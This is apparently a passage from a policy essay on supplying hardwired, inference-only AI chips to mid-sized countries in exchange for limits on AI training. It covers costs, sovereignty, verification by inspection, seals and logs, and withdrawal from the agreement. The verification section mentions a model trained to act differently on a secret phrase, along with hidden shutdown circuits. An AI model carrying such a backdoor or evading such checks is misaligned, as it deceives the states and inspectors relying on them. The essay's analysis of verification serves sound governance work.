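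The draft agreement makes no special provision for chips that can't train. It measures a group of chips by arithmetic speed, so about 120 of Taalas's HC1 cards in one place would need monitoring, assuming each multiplication involves an 8-bit number, though inspectors could apply lighter checks at some sites. The draft also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Anyone who wanted to design a new hardwired chip would need permission.

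No publicly known official scheme has offered chips that can't train models in exchange for limits on training. The closest official idea is the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 request for GPUs that could not join large clusters, which the Bureau wanted for export sales, not for a treaty.

### An offer to a mid-sized country

Suppose a country of 30 million people wants an AI assistant for its public services. Ten million people each make ten requests a day, with a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500. That comes to 150 billion tokens a day. If demand in the busiest hour is three times the average, the chips have to process about 3.5 million prompt tokens and generate about 1.7 million answer tokens every second.

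| Hardware | Model | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC1, hardwired | Llama 3.1 8B | 100 to 310 | 26 to 77 kW |
| Liu and colleagues' hardwired design, simulated only | gpt-oss-120b | 336 | about 150 kW |
| Groq 3 LPU, programmable | gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 to 3,100 | no figure |
| H100 GPU | gpt-oss-120b | 580 to 1,740 | 0.8 to 2.3 MW |

These are rough estimates, because nobody has published speeds for this mix of reading and writing. The low figure for the HC1 assumes reading takes no time, and the high figure assumes it is as slow as writing. For the H100, the low figure uses the 8,973 tokens per second that SemiAnalysis measured for reading and writing together, and the high figure uses only the roughly 1,000 tokens per second that each GPU wrote. The LPU figures assume a rack of 256 chips, which has the peak speed of about 155 H100s, uses that speed as efficiently as the GPUs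 do. Nvidia did not report the LPX rack's power draw in its published test, so the table omits it. The GPUs draw 1.3 kilowatts each, including a share of the server. None of the power figures include cooling.

The HC1 needs far less power than the GPUs, but it runs a much weaker model. It also can't handle conversations longer than about 7,200 tokens, and the actual limit is probably far lower. The LPUs run the better model, but the country would need more of them than GPUs. With the LPUs, the country would also have 4 to 12 racks that it could program for training, enough to hold the training data of a model with tens of billions of weights.

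The GPUs would cost $6 million to $18 million a year at SemiAnalysis' rate of $1.17 per GPU-hour, or $0.60 to $1.80 per user. Many mid-sized countries could afford that without any agreement. But the same GPUs could pre-train DeepSeek-V3 in two to six months if their owner had DeepSeek's skill and data and stopped serving the public. V3 took about three times the computation that the MIRI draft would allow for any training run. A supplier that wants to prevent such runs therefore has good reason to offer something other than GPUs, even for a service this modest.

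Hardwiring a good model for one country makes no financial sense. H100s would cost the country $18 million to $54 million over three years, while Liu and colleagues first estimated that designing and producing a hardwired gpt-oss-120b would cost $184 million. Between four and eleven countries of this size would have to share the chips before the fixed cost fell below what they would have spent on H100s. An agreement could help by committing many members to the same model in advance, which a chip company can't do with ordinary customers.

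### What the recipient gives up

With a hardwired chip, the supplier chooses the model. Meta supports Llama 3.1 in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Arabic, Swahili or Indonesian, so a country whose main language is not supported would start with a worse product. Text in languages that are rare in the training data also tends to break into more tokens, so the same letter from a citizen would take up more of the chip's small memory and more computing time.

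The country could use an adapter to improve the model's command of its language, but the supplier might insist on approving the adapter first, and adapters trained on medical or court records might reveal sensitive information. The two sides would have to settle this before the factory made the chips.

Updates would also depend on the supplier, because newer models and safety fixes would require new cards. An agreement could promise replacements every two years, say, but the recipient would have to trust the supplier to pay for them after a change of government.

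A programmable inference accelerator avoids most of these losses because the recipient can load any model that fits, but that flexibility also gives the supplier much less assurance.

Hardwired chips give the recipient some independence, because once delivered they work without an internet connection and the supplier can't turn them off unless it has built in a way to do so. The supplier could instead keep the hardware and rent out access to it. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argues that renting out chips in American data centres could bring the United States many of the same benefits as exporting them. A foreign ministry using rented chips would get newer models, but it would send its citizens' data abroad and could lose access in a diplomatic dispute.

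### Second-class technology

Recipients could object that the powerful countries are keeping the important technology and giving away a lesser version. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has faced this complaint for decades, and Belfield expects his proposal to face it too, since it would allow only some states to hold a dangerous capability. He thinks big chip importers without effective AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, would resent the limits.

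The United States has already tried sorting countries openly. The AI diffusion rule, issued at the end of the Biden administration, split the world into three groups for chip purchases, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that countries in the middle group could earn better access, but never the same access as those allies. A week before the rule was due to take effect in May 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace it with something simpler.

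A deal based on chips that can't train models would restrict peaceful uses more than the nuclear treaty does. The treaty recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Japan enriches uranium under IAEA inspection, even though enrichment can also produce material for bombs. A country that depended entirely on hardwired chips could not train even a small medical model in its own language. The MIRI draft would instead let members train small models freely and medium-sized ones with approval, and its limits would also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries would start as the only members of its governing council, each with a veto, so other countries would have little say over changes to the limits.

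Supporters can reply that some access is better than none. Belfield defends his agreement similarly, arguing that American export controls already restrict access to advanced chips and are likely to continue, so an agreement would at least give excluded states a way to get them. But members of his agreement would receive unrestricted chips. For chips that can't train, the reply is convincing when a country can't afford GPUs or can't get a licence to import them. The country in the worked example could probably do both, so it would have little reason to give up training in exchange for weaker hardware worth a few million dollars a year.

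The offer is therefore less attractive to a country the more able it is to train a dangerous model. China would not stop large training runs in exchange for HC1 cards. Scher and Thiergart note that verification is easier when fewer governments hold most of the computing power, because fewer have to take part.

The case for including smaller countries is that they may later be able to train models that are out of their reach today. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 2,000 GPUs to train today would take about 25 in four years. A supplier might therefore want a country to accept limits on training while that country still has little to lose.

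### How each side checks the deal

The supplier needs to know that the recipient can't repurpose the chips. If the weights are in mask ROM, it hardly needs to check, because nobody can rewrite them. Harack, Trager and colleagues warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unrestricted physical access by a competent state undermines any control built into hardware. That warning applies to locks, such as a check on adapter signatures or a licence code, so a supplier should rely on those only where it could tolerate their failure.

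Other members of the agreement also need to know that the supplier shipped the design it declared. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors visit chip factories and examine a sample of chips, possibly partway through production. This would suit hardwired chips because inspectors could see the layers that hold the weights before the factory covered them.

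The recipient has a harder problem, because a chip from abroad could contain a hidden circuit that shuts it down on command or sends out data, and the model could have been trained to behave differently when it sees a secret phrase. Keeping the chips offline would block a remote command but not a shutdown set off by a timer. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that doesn't trust the chip's designer has to confirm that the finished chip matches the published design and that the design contains nothing harmful. They propose taking apart a random sample of chips layer by layer. To save time, a laboratory could take apart many copies at once, each down to a different layer.

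A back door built into the photomasks would be in every chip made with them, so examining one chip thoroughly could reveal it. If the supplier had altered only 1% of the chips, however, the recipient would have to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one. The examination destroys the chips, and 300 is nearly the whole delivery of HC1 cards in the worked example. Few mid-sized countries have a laboratory that could do this work, although several recipients could share one. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't rule out back doors in advanced chips unless they also observe how companies design and make them. Otherwise, states would have to use older, simpler and slower chips or accept the risk.

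Looking for back doors in a hardwired chip also means photographing the circuits that hold its weights. A supplier that wanted to keep the model secret could not allow this, so the recipient would have to take the chip on trust. With an open model, the recipient could compare the wiring with the published weights, or run the same weights on an ordinary computer and check that the answers match. Neither test would catch a hidden behaviour that was in the published weights, but outside researchers could study the weights. Open models are therefore much easier to share under an agreement than secret ones.

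GPUs need continuing supervision because their owner can change what they do at any time. The main methods are records, seals and inspection.

- **Records:** Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a log of every job, including enough detail to repeat a training run. Inspectors would rerun small parts in a data centre that both sides trust and check that the results match.
- **Seals and cameras:** The IAEA uses more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites. Similar devices could show whether anyone had moved or opened the chips.
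- **Inspection:** *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice visits at which inspectors choose chips at random by serial number and look for tampering.

Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to reduce how often inspectors see an operator's code. Inspectors would watch the code run once for an approved job and record its power use and network traffic. They would ask to see the code again only if later readings looked different. Combining independent checks also makes cheating harder to hide. In an example by Harack and colleagues, a cheat who has a 20% chance of evading one check and a 5% chance of evading another has a 1% chance of evading both.

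For a single site, this supervision is probably cheaper than a special chip. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Ten inspectors at $200,000 a year each would add only $2 million a year to the cost of the GPUs in the worked example. A recipient that already had GPUs would need inspectors whichever chips it received, because the new chips could free its existing GPUs for training.

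Some recipients would give something up to avoid inspectors, though. A government may not want foreigners in a building that processes its tax and health records, and hardwired chips would let it accept the deal without inspectors. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommends privacy-preserving technology to ease partner countries' concerns about sovereignty in chip deals. Hardwired chips also have an advantage over inspection for the supplier, because their limits remain even if the recipient expels all the inspectors.

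### Making the chips and leaving the agreement

Few companies could supply the chips. AMD now owns Taalas, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the HC1, so the United States and Taiwan would control the most advanced hardwired design. Producing enough chips would not be a problem. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 chips of the HC1's size, so even if half failed, eleven wafers would meet the highest estimate in the worked example.

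Hardwired chips might also avoid the worst shortages. CNAS (2026) argues that AI chips are so scarce that each one sent to a competitor leaves one fewer for American companies and allies. If Anyone Builds It, a website accompanying a book by two MIRI researchers, lists the tightest supply-chain bottlenecks, including TSMC's 5-nanometre factories and the two or three companies that dominate HBM. The HC1 avoids both, because TSMC makes it in a 6-nanometre process and it has no HBM. That would make the chips easier to supply but harder to monitor, because the website suggests identifying AI chips partly by their large amounts of HBM. China also makes AI chips, and Liu and colleagues' design comes mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so China might eventually offer hardwired chips of its own.

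A state can leave most treaties. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later, despite sanctions. The MIRI draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up its large groups of chips or let inspectors disable them. A state that had decided to break its promises might do neither. The drafters mention stronger options, including switches that let other members shut down the chips, licences that several states must renew, and placing the hardware in a third country.

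Another option is to build the agreement's rules into programmable chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips that would block the training of models above a certain size unless the models passed safety checks. No member could rewrite the rules alone, so a state that left the agreement would still have restricted chips. A state able to make its own chips could gradually replace them, but the other members would have time to react. These chips would be far more useful than hardwired ones, but their restrictions would depend on security features that a state could attack in its own laboratories.

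A state that left the agreement could keep its hardwired chips but still could not change the built-in model, so the supplier would have less reason to demand them back. The supplier would also have less influence over whether the state stayed. Belfield expects members of his agreement to remain partly because chips go out of date too quickly to stockpile. However, a ministry satisfied with an old model could keep using it for as long as the cards worked. A licence that expired every month would restore the supplier's influence, but the recipient would lose its main reason for preferring the chips to a cloud account.
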